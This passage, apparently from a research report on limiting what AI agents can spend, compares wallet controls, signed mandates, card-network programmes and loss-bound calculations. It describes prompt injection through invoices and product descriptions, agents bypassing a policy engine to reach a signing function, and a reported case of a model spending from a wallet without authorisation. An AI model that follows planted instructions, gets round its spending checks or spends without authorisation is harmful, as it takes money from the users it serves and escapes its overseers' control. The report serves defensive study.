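where e depends on the message and k is a random number used once. If k is also a sum, k₁ + k₂, each party can compute its own part, sᵢ = kᵢ + exᵢ, and the two parts add up to s. Neither party learns the other's share, and nobody has to assemble the full key. The signatures that Ethereum normally uses need a more complicated calculation, but it achieves the same thing.

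A split key enforces spending rules only when one party refuses to contribute its share to payments that break them. Circle, which issues USDC, offers an agent wallet with a key split in two, daily or monthly spending limits, and lists of permitted and blocked addresses. Circle says that the agent never has access to a share and that Circle cannot move funds without the user's authorisation. The agent operates the wallet through a command-line program, so the protection also depends on what that program lets the agent do in the user's name.

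A policy server does all the signing. The agent sends it a payment request, and the server signs only if the rules allow the payment. Fireblocks, a company that safeguards digital assets for businesses, sells such a service for x402 payments. Its customers can set a cap per payment, a cap per hour or day, a list of recipients, and an amount above which a person must approve the payment on a phone.

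Fireblocks warns that its x402 agent has no spending limit in its own code. As a convenience, the agent can check that the account has enough money before it pays, but without a rule on the server, it pays whatever the seller asks. The company recommends giving each agent a separate account with a small balance to limit the damage if somebody writes a rule badly.

| Mechanism | Where the check happens | What would defeat it |
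|---|---|---|
| Plain private key | The network checks only the signature, sequence number and balance | Anyone who obtains the key, or an agent that misuses it |
| Token allowance | In the token's contract | An excessive allowance or a flaw in the token |
| Session key | In the wallet's contract | A missing rule, a flaw in the wallet or EntryPoint, or access to the owner's key |
| ERC-7710 delegation | In the Delegation Manager | An unrestricted delegation or a faulty manager |
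| Split key | At a party that holds a share, before signing | Control of both shares, or a party that signs without checking |
| Policy server | On the server, before signing | A bad rule, a compromised server or another route to the key |

An agent with a session key gains nothing by tampering with the software around it, because the computers that maintain the blockchain run the wallet's check. With a policy server or a split key, the blockchain receives an ordinary signature that doesn't show whether anyone checked the payment. The firm also has to trust whoever runs the server. However, the server can apply one policy across several blockchains and wait for a person's approval, which is awkward to build into a contract.

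### Draft, final and in use

A standard's official status is a poor guide to whether anyone uses it, though ERC-4337 is both final and heavily used. Lee reports about 1.22 billion UserOperations from 62.9 million account addresses by mid-2026. But in most months of the preceding year, someone other than the user paid the fee for 90–99% of the operations in his figures, so applications seem to have adopted the standard largely to spare their users that fee. Lee considers session keys a narrow success, useful where repeated signing had become a nuisance, and thinks fine-grained permissions still lack a product that needs them. The totals are therefore weak evidence that spending limits like the firm's are common.

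ERC-8196 was also final by 13 August 2026, five months after Cronian and Johnson created it. "Final" means that the text will not change, not that anyone has tested the design with real money. The specification names no wallet that uses it, and it lists open questions about how to contain an agent that breaks its policy.

ERC-7710 is still a draft, and *A map of the agent-mandate ERCs* found no posts in its forum discussion since April 2025. The draft's security section ended with a note that it needed discussion. MetaMask has nevertheless built the standard into its developer tools, although its earlier guide, *ERC-7710*, labelled the feature experimental. ERC-7715 and ERC-8199 are also drafts, as is ERC-8226, which would let regulated tokens check an agent's permission before each transfer. A firm choosing a wallet in 2026 would learn more from the wallet's code and its record in use than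 from the standards its maker says it follows.

### Three requirements for an enforcement layer

In computer security, a component that checks every attempt to use something valuable is called a reference monitor. The classical requirements, from a 1972 study for the US Air Force, are that nobody subject to the monitor can tamper with it, that the system invokes it on every attempt, and that it is small enough for people to verify.

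How well a smart-contract wallet resists tampering depends mainly on who can replace its code or change its policy. The agent cannot edit a contract on a public blockchain, but many wallets let the owner install new code. If the agent obtains the owner's key, it can change the policy just as the owner can.

The requirement that every attempt pass through the monitor is easier to violate by accident. An old allowance may still let another address take money from the account without using the session key. Ethereum's EIP-7702 lets an ordinary account behave like a smart-contract wallet without moving to a new address, but the original private key still controls everything. An agent that finds that key in a forgotten file can ignore the session key's limits. Lee notes that a complete transition would also have to let the owner permanently remove the old key.

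The firm's policy is short enough to read in a minute, but it depends on much more code, including the rest of the wallet, the USDC contract and EntryPoint. *Improving UserOperation Execution Safety in EntryPoint v0.9* describes a high-severity flaw in EntryPoint that allowed UserOperations to run inside a sequence of calls that an attacker controlled. Version 0.9 prevents this. The flaw's practical impact was limited when researchers found it, but a mistake in a shared contract can affect many wallets at once. Sharing a contract also gives many people a reason to examine the same code, which is probably better than every wallet having its own unexamined version.

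### How a bypass voids the guarantee

*AESP* (Wang, 2026) illustrates why the monitor must see every request. AESP, the Agent Economic Sovereignty Protocol, is a software library that checks an agent's payments before signing them. Its policy engine runs eight checks in a fixed order: the amount, the time of day, the payee, the blockchain, the type of action, whether this is the first payment under the policy, the balance that would remain, and the daily, weekly and monthly budgets. If a payment passes all eight, the library signs it. Otherwise it asks the owner.

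Suppose the bookkeeping agent, following a malicious invoice, tries to pay $1,200 to a thirteenth company. The program that runs the agent might have two routes to a signature:

```
intended route:   request → eight checks → sign → network
bypass:           request → sign → network
```

On the intended route, the payment fails the amount and payee checks, and the owner gets a request for approval. If the agent bypasses the policy engine, the signing function produces a valid signature for the same payment and the network accepts it. The eight checks still work, but they have no effect on this payment. Wang therefore assumes that the wallet is deployed so that the agent can reach the signing function only through the policy engine, and states that the guarantee is void if the agent can call the function directly.

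To meet this condition in a web browser, Wang puts the policy engine and the signing code together in a separate process that accepts only payment requests. The process reads the payee and amount from the payment itself, not from the agent's description of it. Otherwise an agent could describe a payment as $40 to the paper supplier but submit one for $4,000 to somebody else. The owner must review any payment that the process cannot interpret or that is in a currency the policy sets no limit for. The currency rule would have held up Lobstar Wilde's accidental transfer. The process keeps the policy and spending totals where the agent cannot write to them, and accepts changes only with the owner's signature.

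The design has weak points even when the agent cannot bypass it. If an agent has several policies, AESP approves a payment that satisfies any one of them. The firm could limit payments to $1,000 in one policy but forget about a broader emergency policy that still allows larger ones. The owner can freeze the agent at any time, but this does not recall a signed payment or cancel an allowance that the agent already has on the blockchain.

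Wang reports 208 software tests but no results yet on how well AESP stops unauthorised payments. The planned experiment includes 1,000 unauthorised requests, of which AESP should block at least 90%. But about 950 of them break a rule that the eight checks test directly, so software that works as written should catch around 95%. The experiment also sends the requests to the policy engine, so it would miss an agent that calls the signing function without going through it. A more informative test would give a hostile program the same access that an agent has in a real installation and see whether it could get a signature for a payment that the policy forbids.

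## What does a signed mandate prove when an agent pays by card or online?

When an agent shops with a card, the shop and the bank have to decide whether the cardholder allowed the purchase, because no smart-contract wallet checks the payment. Several payment companies propose to settle this with a mandate, a signed record of what a user has permitted an agent to buy or pay. Google published one such design, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025.

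### Who signs and who checks

Suppose the owner of the bookkeeping firm asks a shopping agent for "a good laptop under $900". AP2's current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, requires two mandates for the purchase. A Checkout Mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. A Payment Mandate covers the amount, the payee and the card, and goes to the companies that handle the money. Either mandate can be closed, authorising one particular purchase, or open, listing conditions that a later purchase must meet.

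The agent drafts both mandates but cannot sign them for the user. It sends them to a trusted surface, such as a screen in a wallet app, which displays the text, confirms who the user is and produces the signature. The trusted surface has to run on ordinary code without a language model, because AP2 treats every agent as a possible attacker.

If the owner is present, the purchase follows roughly these steps, adapted from AP2's *Flow Examples*:

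1. The agent finds a laptop that costs $849 with tax and delivery. The merchant signs a description of the cart.
2. The agent drafts a closed Checkout Mandate and a closed Payment Mandate. Both include a hash of the signed cart, which is a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the cart.
3. The trusted surface shows the owner the purchase. The owner approves it with a fingerprint, and the surface signs both mandates.
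4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to a credential provider, such as a digital wallet. The provider checks it and issues a token that stands in for the card number.
5. The merchant checks that the Checkout Mandate matches the cart and passes the token to its payment processor. The processor checks that the token belongs to this cart, and the bank that issued the card approves or declines the payment.
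6. The merchant and the processor return signed receipts.

If every suitable laptop is too expensive that day, the owner can sign open mandates and leave. These name the agent's public key, so nobody else can use them. When a price falls, the agent assembles a cart, signs the closed mandates with its own key and presents them with the open ones. The merchant checks the cart against the conditions on the goods, and the credential provider checks the payment against the conditions on the money. Either can ask for the owner's direct approval if it cannot tell whether a condition holds.

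The Payment Mandate contains only a hash of the cart, so the credential provider can check the amount and the payee but not whether the cart holds a laptop. The merchant, who profits from the sale, must make that check. A dishonest merchant could skip it, although the signed records would count against them in a dispute.

A manipulated agent could also present the same open mandates to two shops at once and buy two laptops. Each purchase would meet the owner's conditions. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* forbids this, but the main safeguard is ordinary code in the shopping agent's software. Credential providers and card networks may reject the second purchase, but they don't have to. A company that wants a strict limit should therefore choose a provider that keeps its own record of how often the agent has used each mandate.

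### Turning "a good laptop under $900" into a mandate

In simplified form, the owner's open mandates might look like this:

```
open Checkout Mandate
    merchants:  Shop A or Shop B
    items:      one of  LT-204 "14-inch laptop, 16 GB"
                        LT-311 "15-inch laptop, 16 GB"
    quantity:   1

open Payment Mandate
    payees:     Shop A or Shop B
    amount:     at most 90,000 US cents
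    use only with the Checkout Mandate above
```

The mandate captures the price limit best, though not perfectly. The limit applies to the whole payment. If it is $900, an $860 laptop with 8% sales tax would cost $928.80 and the payment would fail, even if the owner meant the price before tax. A payment of exactly $900 would pass. Developers also have to check the units. AP2 defines this limit in whole cents, but its short example gives a maximum of 100.50, which looks like dollars. The documentation doesn't state a unit for a separate limit on total spending.

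The mandate lists two product numbers instead of "laptop" because AP2 has no standard condition for a type of product. Without those numbers, it would also allow $890 worth of phone cases. The mandate leaves out "good" entirely. The agent decided which models were good when it drew up the list, before the owner signed anything. A developer could define a new condition, such as a minimum amount of memory, but the merchant's software would have to recognise it, since AP2 counts an unknown condition as failed. Even then, a memory requirement wouldn't rule out a laptop with a terrible battery.

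Product titles create another gap, because the owner reads "14-inch laptop, 16 GB" but AP2's rule for matching items has the merchant compare only the product number. An agent following a planted instruction could put that title beside the number of a worse laptop. The trusted surface could guard against this by looking up the number in the shop's catalogue before showing the item to the owner.

AP2 requires the agent to restate the purchase request as it has interpreted it, and the owner must approve this before leaving. The owner might notice a poor list if they know about laptops, but probably wouldn't if they delegated the choice because they know nothing about them.

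### What a valid signature shows

The signature on a mandate shows only that this exact text was signed with a particular key. Connecting that key to the user takes further trust. AP2 allows an outside issuer to give the user a signing credential, but it also allows the company behind the agent to sign for the user with its own key after its app has obtained the user's consent. In that case, merchants have to trust that the company obtained that consent.

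Even if the owner personally approved the text, the signature doesn't show that the text matches what the owner meant, as the missing word "good" illustrates. It also doesn't show that the agent chose well, because the agent signs the final purchase with its own key when the owner is absent.

The merchant's signature on the cart shows that it offered the laptop at that price, and its receipt shows that it accepted the order. Neither shows that anyone shipped the laptop or that it arrived.

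The records are still useful in a dispute. If the owner denies approving the purchase, the merchant can produce the Checkout Mandate, and the hashes link it to the payment. AP2 leaves it to others to decide how to resolve disputes, and the legal effect of the owner's authorisation is a separate question.

### Steering the agent before anyone signs

Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026) tested in *Whispers of Wealth* whether attackers could influence a purchase without breaking any signature. They built a shopping system that followed AP2's earlier design, with four agents all running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents handled shopping, the merchant's products, payment processing and the users' stored credentials. Every trial used the same request, for outdoor basketball shoes, and all the data were synthetic.

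The first attacker was a merchant who hid instructions in a product description to make the agent rank that product first. Without the attack, the system recommended sensible shoes in all ten trials, apart from one minor glitch. With it, the merchant's product came first in all ten, and in six the ranking clearly contradicted what the user wanted. The second attacker was a user who tried to get other people's details from the system. The system revealed them in two of ten trials and made a partial attempt in three more.

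With only ten trials, ten successes are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 69%, and two successes with a rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The researchers also tested only one model and one shopping request, using attacks they had written by hand. The first experiment measured rankings, not completed purchases, and this version of AP2 still required the user to approve the cart, so a user who looked closely might have refused the shoes. The result is more worrying for purchases made while the user is absent, because nobody checks the cart before the agent pays.

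The leak of customer details is a different kind of failure. A mandate can't keep one customer's data from another if the program that controls access to the data lets a language model decide who is asking. The researchers' system had this weakness, but other systems built on AP2 need not have it.

The experiments tested an earlier version of AP2, which used an Intent Mandate for the user's goals, a Cart Mandate for the transaction and a Payment Mandate. According to AP2's roadmap, that design initially supported only purchases with the user present. Version 0.2 replaced the three earlier mandates with the open and closed mandates. It also requires ordinary code to carry out every check, even where a merchant or credential provider also uses a language model. This should make leaks like those in the second experiment less likely.

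The new version of AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injections like the first attack, and relies on the signed conditions to limit the damage from a bad choice. In the laptop example, a malicious description could still steer the agent to the worse of the two models. If the agent read the description before the owner signed, the description could also influence which models were on the list.

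Google has handed further work on AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards. Lumar (2026), a company that analyses websites, dates the donation to April. As of 28 July, it had found no verified use of AP2 by an outside company in live commerce.

### What Mastercard and Visa add

The card networks use similar records and also control who may connect an agent to a card and what the agent receives. In Mastercard's programme, Agent Pay, the agent gets an Agentic Token instead of a card number. Mastercard's *Scaling agentic commerce with trust* describes these tokens as allowing programmable controls on each transaction. Visa's programme, Visa Intelligent Commerce, also requires agent companies to join its token service. A copied token with tight limits should be worth much less to a thief than the card number, though how much less depends on the limits the issuer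 sets.

Both networks also try to identify the agent making a request. Visa requires companies to register with the Visa Agent Registry Service and complete certification and security checks, according to its developer instructions. An agent then signs its web requests under the Trusted Agent Protocol, which Visa (2025) developed with the internet company Cloudflare. The merchant or its service provider checks the signature against Visa's registry, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*.

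Mastercard's programme likewise uses registered and verified agents, according to *Agentic Payments & Settlement*, a guide from Nevermined, which sells payment software for agents. Registration helps a shop tell a known shopping agent from an anonymous bot. It doesn't help much against prompt injection, since a registered agent that has read a malicious product description still signs its requests correctly.

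Mastercard has published a specification called Verifiable Intent, which PPC Land's *Mastercard and Google's new trust layer could reshape how AI buys* describes as a tamper-resistant record of what the user authorised. Mastercard designed it to work with AP2, and Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* says the design should also work with other payment networks. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions* lists Google among the specification's backers.

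Visa's requirements include Payment Passkeys, which let cardholders confirm their identity on their own device. A passkey is good evidence that the right person approved something, but the record of what they approved must come from the request they saw. Verifiable Intent deals directly with that record, but it has the same difficulty as AP2 with a word like "good".

Zhang and colleagues point out that card networks authorise each payment separately, which poorly suits an agent that makes many tiny payments during one task. Mastercard seems to be addressing this with Agent Pay for Machines, added in 2026, which Nevermined says covers continuous and high-frequency payments.

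### Paying within a web request

The x402 protocol, which carries small stablecoin payments between programs, puts the price and the payment into the same exchange as the service. Suppose the bookkeeping agent wants to look up a supplier's registration details, and a website charges five cents for the lookup. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A402*, describe how the exchange works:

1. The agent requests the details. The website replies with the code 402 and its payment terms.
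2. The agent signs a payment of five cents and sends the request again with the payment attached.
3. The website passes the payment to a facilitator, a company that checks it and will later submit it to the blockchain.
4. The website looks up the details but doesn't send them yet.
5. The facilitator submits the payment. Once the blockchain confirms it, the website sends the details to the agent.

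The agent needs no account with the website, and the website never handles a card. The signature covers only the transfer, so any limit on the price has to come from the policy. AP2's developers have published sample code that combines their mandates with x402, so a user could sign conditions for these payments too.

Estimates of x402 usage differ widely. Li and colleagues cite more than 100 million payments worth $24 million in its first seven months, well above the project's own count. The two counts may cover different facilitators.

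### Why payment does not prove delivery

In the exchange above, the website does the work before it has the money. If the payment fails, perhaps because the agent has already spent its balance elsewhere, the website is not paid for that work. The agent pays before it receives anything, so a dishonest website could take the five cents and send nothing, and the blockchain would still show a successful payment.

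Changing the order of payment and delivery only moves the risk between the agent and the website. Zhang and colleagues describe a stricter version in which the website waits for the blockchain to confirm payment before it starts work. This protects the website, but the agent could pay and receive nothing. If the website delivered first, the agent could take the details and refuse to pay. Most users would accept an occasional five-cent loss and avoid that website in future. Losing $300 on a report from an unknown seller would be harder to accept, especially when nobody can reverse the payment.

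A402 is a proposal to make payment and delivery happen together. The buyer locks a deposit on the blockchain, and the two sides then settle many purchases from it without recording each one there. A vault, which is a program in sealed hardware, manages the deposit and handles the buyer's side of each purchase. The seller's program also runs in sealed hardware, which can produce an attestation, a signed statement identifying the program it is running.

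For each request, the seller's hardware does the work, picks a random secret number t and encrypts the result with it. It sends the encrypted result to the vault, along with an incomplete signature on the payment that only t can complete. In the simplest kind of signature, the incomplete part is a number s′, and the completed one is

s = s′ + t.

The vault checks the incomplete signature and approves the payment on condition that the seller completes the signature. Normally the seller then reveals t, the secret that unlocks the result, directly to the vault, which releases the money and decrypts the result. If the vault doesn't respond, the seller can claim the money on the blockchain by publishing s. The vault already has s′, so it can compute t = s − s′ and decrypt the result. In both cases, the seller cannot collect the payment without revealing t.

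The arithmetic ensures that the vault gets t, but a seller who controlled the program could encrypt nonsense, so the hardware has to ensure that t unlocks something useful. The hardware also prevents the seller from using its signing key freely, because the seller could then create a new signature for the payment without revealing t. Li and colleagues assume that the hardware works as intended and leave out side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as timing or memory use.

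The seller can still go unpaid for its work if the vault never approves the payment, though the buyer would not get a readable result either. In Li and colleagues' own tests, the system handled up to 2,875 requests per second with a delay of about 350 milliseconds. Its blockchain costs stay the same however many requests the two sides exchange, while x402's grow with every payment.

A402 can prove that an approved program ran and that the buyer can read its output. But if the supplier register is out of date, the agent still pays for a wrong answer. The method also requires a product that the seller can encrypt, so it could work for the registration details but not for the laptop.

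## How much can an agent lose inside its limits?

Wallet rules and signed mandates both allow bad payments that satisfy the policy, but they can limit their total. The loss bound is the most a user can lose while the enforcement layer works as specified.

### Calculating the bound

Suppose a policy allows an agent to spend at most B in each period of length T, and the agent misuses this permission for a time D before anyone stops it. If the periods are fixed, like calendar weeks, the wallet resets its running total to zero whenever a new one begins. The agent can then spend B in every period that the misuse touches, even one it touches for only an hour. A stretch of time D touches at most ⌈D/T⌉ + 1 periods, where ⌈D/T⌉ is D/T rounded up to a whole number, so the loss is at most

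B(⌈D/T⌉ + 1).

For the bookkeeping firm, B is $4,000 and T is seven days. Ten days of undetected misuse can span three calendar weeks, so the firm can lose at most $12,000. In the worst case, an attacker takes over the agent at 11 p.m. on a Sunday and makes four payments of $1,000 before midnight. The total then resets, and the attacker makes four more payments early on Monday, so the firm loses $8,000, twice the weekly limit, within about an hour. The attacker makes the last four payments a week later.

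A rolling period prevents this. Before each payment, the wallet adds up what the agent spent in the previous seven days, so there is no reset at midnight to exploit. Any ten days divide into two stretches of at most seven days each, and the agent can spend at most $4,000 in either. The general bound is

B⌈D/T⌉

when D is not an exact multiple of T. If it is a multiple, the agent may fit in one more budget by paying at the very start and the very end, depending on whether the wallet still counts a payment made exactly one period ago. A rolling total takes more work to maintain because the wallet has to remember when each recent payment happened. Wang's AESP uses rolling totals and reserves the amount as soon as a request passes, so two simultaneous requests cannot both use the same remaining budget.

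Both formulas assume that the account has enough money and the agent's permission hasn't expired. If nobody adds to the firm's $50,000, the bounds are:

| Time before anyone notices | Calendar weeks | Rolling seven days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $8,000 | $4,000 |
| 10 days | $12,000 | $8,000 |
| 30 days | $24,000 | $20,000 |
| 90 days | $50,000 (the whole account) | $50,000 (the whole account) |

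These figures are pessimistic because they treat every payment as a loss. Under the firm's allowlist, a thief would have to be one of the twelve suppliers or control a supplier's account. That makes a large theft less likely, but it doesn't change the maximum loss.

Published worst-case losses can be too low because they leave out an extra cap period. Kite, which is building a blockchain for agents' payments, gives the example of an authorisation that lasts 30 days with a $100 daily cap, and puts the worst case at $3,000. If the authorisation starts at noon and the cap resets at midnight, the 30 days touch 31 calendar days, so the agent can spend the cap 31 times and the worst case is $3,100.

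### Why a cap on each payment is not enough

A cap on each payment limits the total loss only if something also limits the number of payments. Without its weekly limit, the bookkeeping firm could lose all $50,000 in fifty payments of $1,000, which software can make very quickly. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) gives a more ordinary example, in which three permitted $90 purchases of office supplies together exceed a company's daily threshold.

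Splitting payments can also get around limits on much larger sums. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi (2026) simulated a group of colluding agents that split a $1.5 million transfer into orders below a $50,000 cap. The whole amount went through, even though each agent also had a limit on how often it could order. When all the agents drew on one shared budget, only $459,000 went through.

### What makes the bound larger

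Separate budgets add up. If the firm adds a second agent with its own budget of $4,000 a week, the ten-day bound doubles to $24,000. Kite's design has a similar effect when each service provider enforces its own cap. Five providers with daily caps of $100 each would let one agent spend $500 a day, unless a global cap also applies.

In Mohammadi's main simulation, fifty purchasing agents worked for a company that could tolerate $250,000 of unrecoverable exposure in a day. A price alert then gave all of them a reason to buy at once. With only individual limits, they exceeded the company's tolerance in all 300 runs, and their exposure averaged 2.4 times the tolerated amount. Ten agents stayed within the tolerance, while a thousand reached 48 times that amount. A shared budget kept every run within the tolerance. The multiples depend on the simulation's assumptions about prices and behaviour,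 but separate caps would add up under any assumptions.

Slow detection increases the potential loss because the agent gets a new budget each period. OpenAI took three months to find its model's unauthorised wallet spending, and in that time the bookkeeping firm could have lost everything in its account. An automatic shutdown only partly solves this. Mohammadi tested one that stopped all the agents once observed losses reached the company's tolerance. Final losses were 1.03 times the tolerance when losses were detected instantly, but 2.2 times when detection was delayed by one twentieth of the day.

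When an allowance refills automatically, the possible loss grows until someone detects the misuse. Candide's *How to Enable Spend Permissions with the Allowance Module* describes both a recurring allowance and a one-time allowance that never resets. A one-time allowance limits the loss to its amount, however long the misuse lasts. But if the owner renews it every Monday without checking the payments, it works like an allowance that refills weekly. Shorter reset periods also increase the possible loss. Candide's sample code resets the allowance every three minutes, and at that rate a $10 cap would permit $4,800 a day.

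Recurring allowances are still popular because many bills recur. Tempo's *TIP-1011*, a specification for a payments blockchain, adds them for subscriptions, payroll and agents' budgets. Base's *Spend Permissions* combine a recurring allowance with an end date and let the owner revoke the permission early. The end date limits D even if nobody notices the misuse.

The bound in dollars can also change with the token's price. Coinbase has developers set an allowance in units of the token, such as ether or USDC. Suppose the firm allows two ether a week when ether costs $2,000. If the price rises to $3,000, the weekly cap rises from $4,000 to $6,000 and the ten-day bound rises from $12,000 to $18,000, though the policy is the same.

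Stablecoins mostly avoid this problem, though Airre and Lijour note that USDC fell to $0.87 during a banking crisis in March 2023. At that price, a cap of 4,000 USDC would have allowed only $3,480 of spending. A supplier who insisted on $1,000 would have needed about 1,149 USDC, which the firm's limit of 1,000 per payment would have blocked.

### Setting the cap

A cap low enough to prevent serious losses will also stop some honest payments or send them to a person for approval. In one experiment in *APEX* (2026), a spending policy reduced total spending by 27.3%, but only 52.8% of requests succeeded, because the policy blocked those that would have exceeded the budget. Some of the savings may therefore have come from payments the user wanted to make.

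*Insuring Every Action* (2026) simulated an agent that handled customers' refund requests, and counted both wrongly refused and wrongly paid refunds as losses. The average loss was $302 without restrictions and $287 with a fixed cap, so the cap helped very little. A system that allowed riskier actions only as its budget grew had an average loss of $147, while giving the agent slightly more authority than the fixed cap did.

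The bookkeeping firm could compare caps by adding each cap's expected loss to the cost of its interruptions. The probabilities and costs in this example are assumed. There is a 5% chance each year that somebody takes over the agent and spends everything the policy allows for the ten days before the firm notices. Each approval request costs the owner $10 of time. The firm would have to approve 150 payments a year under a $2,000 cap, 25 under a $4,000 cap and two under an $8,000 cap.

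| Weekly cap | Most the firm can lose in ten days | Expected loss per year | Cost of approvals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $6,000 | $300 | $1,500 | $1,800 |
| $4,000 | $12,000 | $600 | $250 | $850 |
| $8,000 | $24,000 | $1,200 | $20 | $1,220 |

The $4,000 cap has the lowest expected cost here, and would for any chance of a takeover between about 2% and 21%. Nobody has a good estimate of that chance, but the firm may not need one. However, if losing $24,000 would bankrupt the firm, it should reject the $8,000 cap even if a takeover is so unlikely that this cap has the lowest expected cost.

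A tight cap gives an attacker another way to cause trouble. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) points out that a manipulated agent can use up its budget and block legitimate work. If the bookkeeping agent spends its $4,000 on unnecessary paper on Monday, it cannot pay the electricity bill on Tuesday. The firm's payments stay within the bound, but it may also owe a late fee.

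A better rule can sometimes reduce the maximum loss without refusing any honest payment. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that must make four payouts of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. The payer has approved an original recipient and one replacement for each payout, but at most one payout may go to its replacement. Suppose the 12-unit payout should go to its replacement, but the payment system cannot verify this before the money is due.

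One option is to cap the total value of payouts to replacements. The cap has to be at least 12 units, or the correct 12-unit payout would fail. A compromised agent could then send 12 units to the outdated original recipient and the three 4-unit payouts to replacements, so that all 24 units go to the wrong people. If the rule instead allows only one payout to a replacement, the worst case falls to 16 units, which is the 12-unit payout plus one 4-unit payout.

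No rule can do better without more information, because those payments look exactly like those in an honest plan that changes the recipient of one small payout. In Zheng and colleagues' tests on larger batches, the second rule reduced the worst case by 16–17% for amounts adapted from simulated bank data, but by less than 3% for another set of payments.

### Losses that a money cap leaves out

A cap on payments does not limit the cost of running the agent. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) gave twelve AI models small budgets to buy data for financial research. Claude Fable 5.2 spent an average of $0.0068 per question on data, while running the model cost about $2.20, more than 300 times as much. An agent stuck in a loop could run up a large bill with its model provider without buying anything.

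The cap doesn't stop an agent from agreeing to debts and contracts, as happened with Sebastian Heyneman's unwanted sponsorship at Davos, and it may not stop the later payments either. If the bookkeeping agent signs a three-year contract with an approved supplier for $900 a month, every instalment satisfies the policy, but the firm has committed to paying $32,400.

Standing permissions are similar. Granting a company an unlimited token allowance adds nothing to that week's total, but the company, or anyone who takes control of its contract, can withdraw the money later. Airre and Lijour recommend that approvals for x402 payments cover an exact amount and expire soon. Zhang and colleagues are concerned more generally that nobody reconsiders the purpose or cumulative effect of standing permissions as the payments go out.

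A trading agent can lose money even if every trade is at a fair price. Suppose an agent trades its whole $50,000 portfolio one hundred times at market prices and pays a 0.3% fee each time. Even if prices never change, about 26% of the money goes to fees, since 0.997¹⁰⁰ is roughly 0.74. A rule that checks only whether each trade is at the market price would allow all of them. *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) measured a deliberate version of this slow drain and found that a budget for cumulative losses limited it but did not prevent it. An agent that can borrow to trade may lose more than it was given.

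Mohammadi proposes to count some of these harms in the budget by charging each action for the loss that would probably remain after any refund or cancellation. A draft order would use little of the budget, and a signed long-term contract would use a great deal of it. This is sensible, but someone has to estimate the charges. When Mohammadi set them at half their correct value, losses exceeded the company's tolerance in 32% of simulated runs, even though the budget appeared to be working.

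### The same fault in many agents

Total losses can be large even if no user loses more than their own cap. Suppose 100,000 people each give an agent a one-time budget of $200, and each has a 1% chance of losing it in a given year. If the failures are independent, about 1,000 people lose their money that year, for a total of $200,000. If the only risk is a single fault that affects everyone, there is a 99% chance that nobody loses anything and a 1% chance that the users lose $20 million together. The average loss is the same in both cases, but a company that had insured its users or promised them refunds would need much larger reserves to cover the shared fault.

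Some evidence suggests that agents running the same model make the same mistakes. In Chen and colleagues' tests, sellers sometimes asked an agent to pay again for data it had already bought. Claude Sonnet 5.5 agreed all nine times, and Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine times. A seller who discovered this could repeat the trick on other Sonnet users.

Mohammadi also analysed runs from AgentDojo, a public set of prompt-injection tests, in which agents doing different tasks encountered the same planted instruction. On average, 84% of the agents exposed to an instruction took the same kind of action, such as making a payment. The share could be quite different among agents used outside these tests.

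Shared faults also limit the benefit of adding safeguards. In a model by Airre and Lijour, five independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time all fail in one of 100,000 cases. If there is also a 1% chance of a fault that defeats all five, the chance that all five fail rises to about 1%. A sixth safeguard would make almost no difference unless it avoided the shared fault.

### When a known maximum is enough

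Spending limits are most convincing when the budget is small. A user who puts $20 into a separate account, with no refills and no way to borrow, knows the most the agent can spend without having to understand the model or predict how an attacker might manipulate it. The limit also applies from the first payment, before the agent has a track record.

Researchers on the T54 team, whose work Fortune (2026) describes, argue that better models make failures less likely but cannot rule them out. They think users who cannot limit their losses will sensibly delegate only low-risk tasks. A user who can afford to lose $20 might reasonably let a mediocre agent try something useful.

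Chen and colleagues' results partly support this. Nine of the twelve models fell for a dishonest seller's trap at least once. Agents also accepted 52 of the 108 requests to pay twice for the same data, though in one published example the second payment was only a tenth of a cent. The researchers recommend basing each model's spending authority on its measured performance. They also run the service through which the agents reached the models, and the sellers were simulated, so the error rates may not carry over to real markets.

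Small budgets add up when there are many of them. An agent with a budget of six cents per task can spend $600 a day if it performs 10,000 tasks a day. The bookkeeping firm's weekly limit also looks modest, but after three months of undetected misuse, the known maximum loss is the entire account.

A purchase may also put much more money at risk than its price. Chen and colleagues asked DeepSeek V4 Pro why the odds of an American interest-rate cut had jumped on a prediction market. The model spent about two cents on data, but its answer scored zero because it had not verified the right market. A user who put $10,000 into a trade because of that answer would risk far more than two cents.

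Finally, the bound holds only if the software enforces it. *Bounded Loops* (2026) reports an enforcement defect that the researchers found in their own system after they had proved limits on an agent's spending. Everything an operator could inspect looked correct. The researchers concluded that they should have asked which test would fail if someone deleted the enforcement code. The bookkeeping firm could run a similar test by having the agent request a payment of $1,200, and then a fifth payment of $1,000 in the same week, to a supplier that has agreed to return the money. The wallet should refuse both.

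## Can a check before signing guarantee what a transaction will do?

The bookkeeping firm's payments are easy to check in advance because a USDC transfer specifies the payee and amount. Many other blockchain transactions don't specify their result. If an agent asks an exchange contract to swap 10,000 USDC for ether, a check before signing can only predict how much ether it will receive. The amount depends on the contract's code and on the blockchain's state (all its balances and stored data) when the swap executes.

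### Three ways to check in advance

An allowlist can cover contracts and functions as well as payees. It is quick, and planted text can't make it allow an exception. But it blocks every legitimate contract that nobody has listed, and it doesn't test whether a listed exchange will give a fair price.

A simulation runs the transaction on a private copy of the blockchain and shows the effect on the wallet, such as 10,000 USDC out and 3.98 ether in. This exposes a fake exchange that takes the money and returns almost nothing, even if nobody has seen its contract before. It doesn't show whether the user wanted the result, so a payment to the wrong person runs without an error in the simulation.

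A second language model can compare the transaction with the user's request. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) describes such a reviewer, which receives the original request and the action awaiting a signature, and answers block, approve or unsure. The design keeps an attacker's free text away from the reviewer. According to the paper, however, an attacker may still choose the value in a permitted field, and the reviewer doesn't reliably verify intent in that case.

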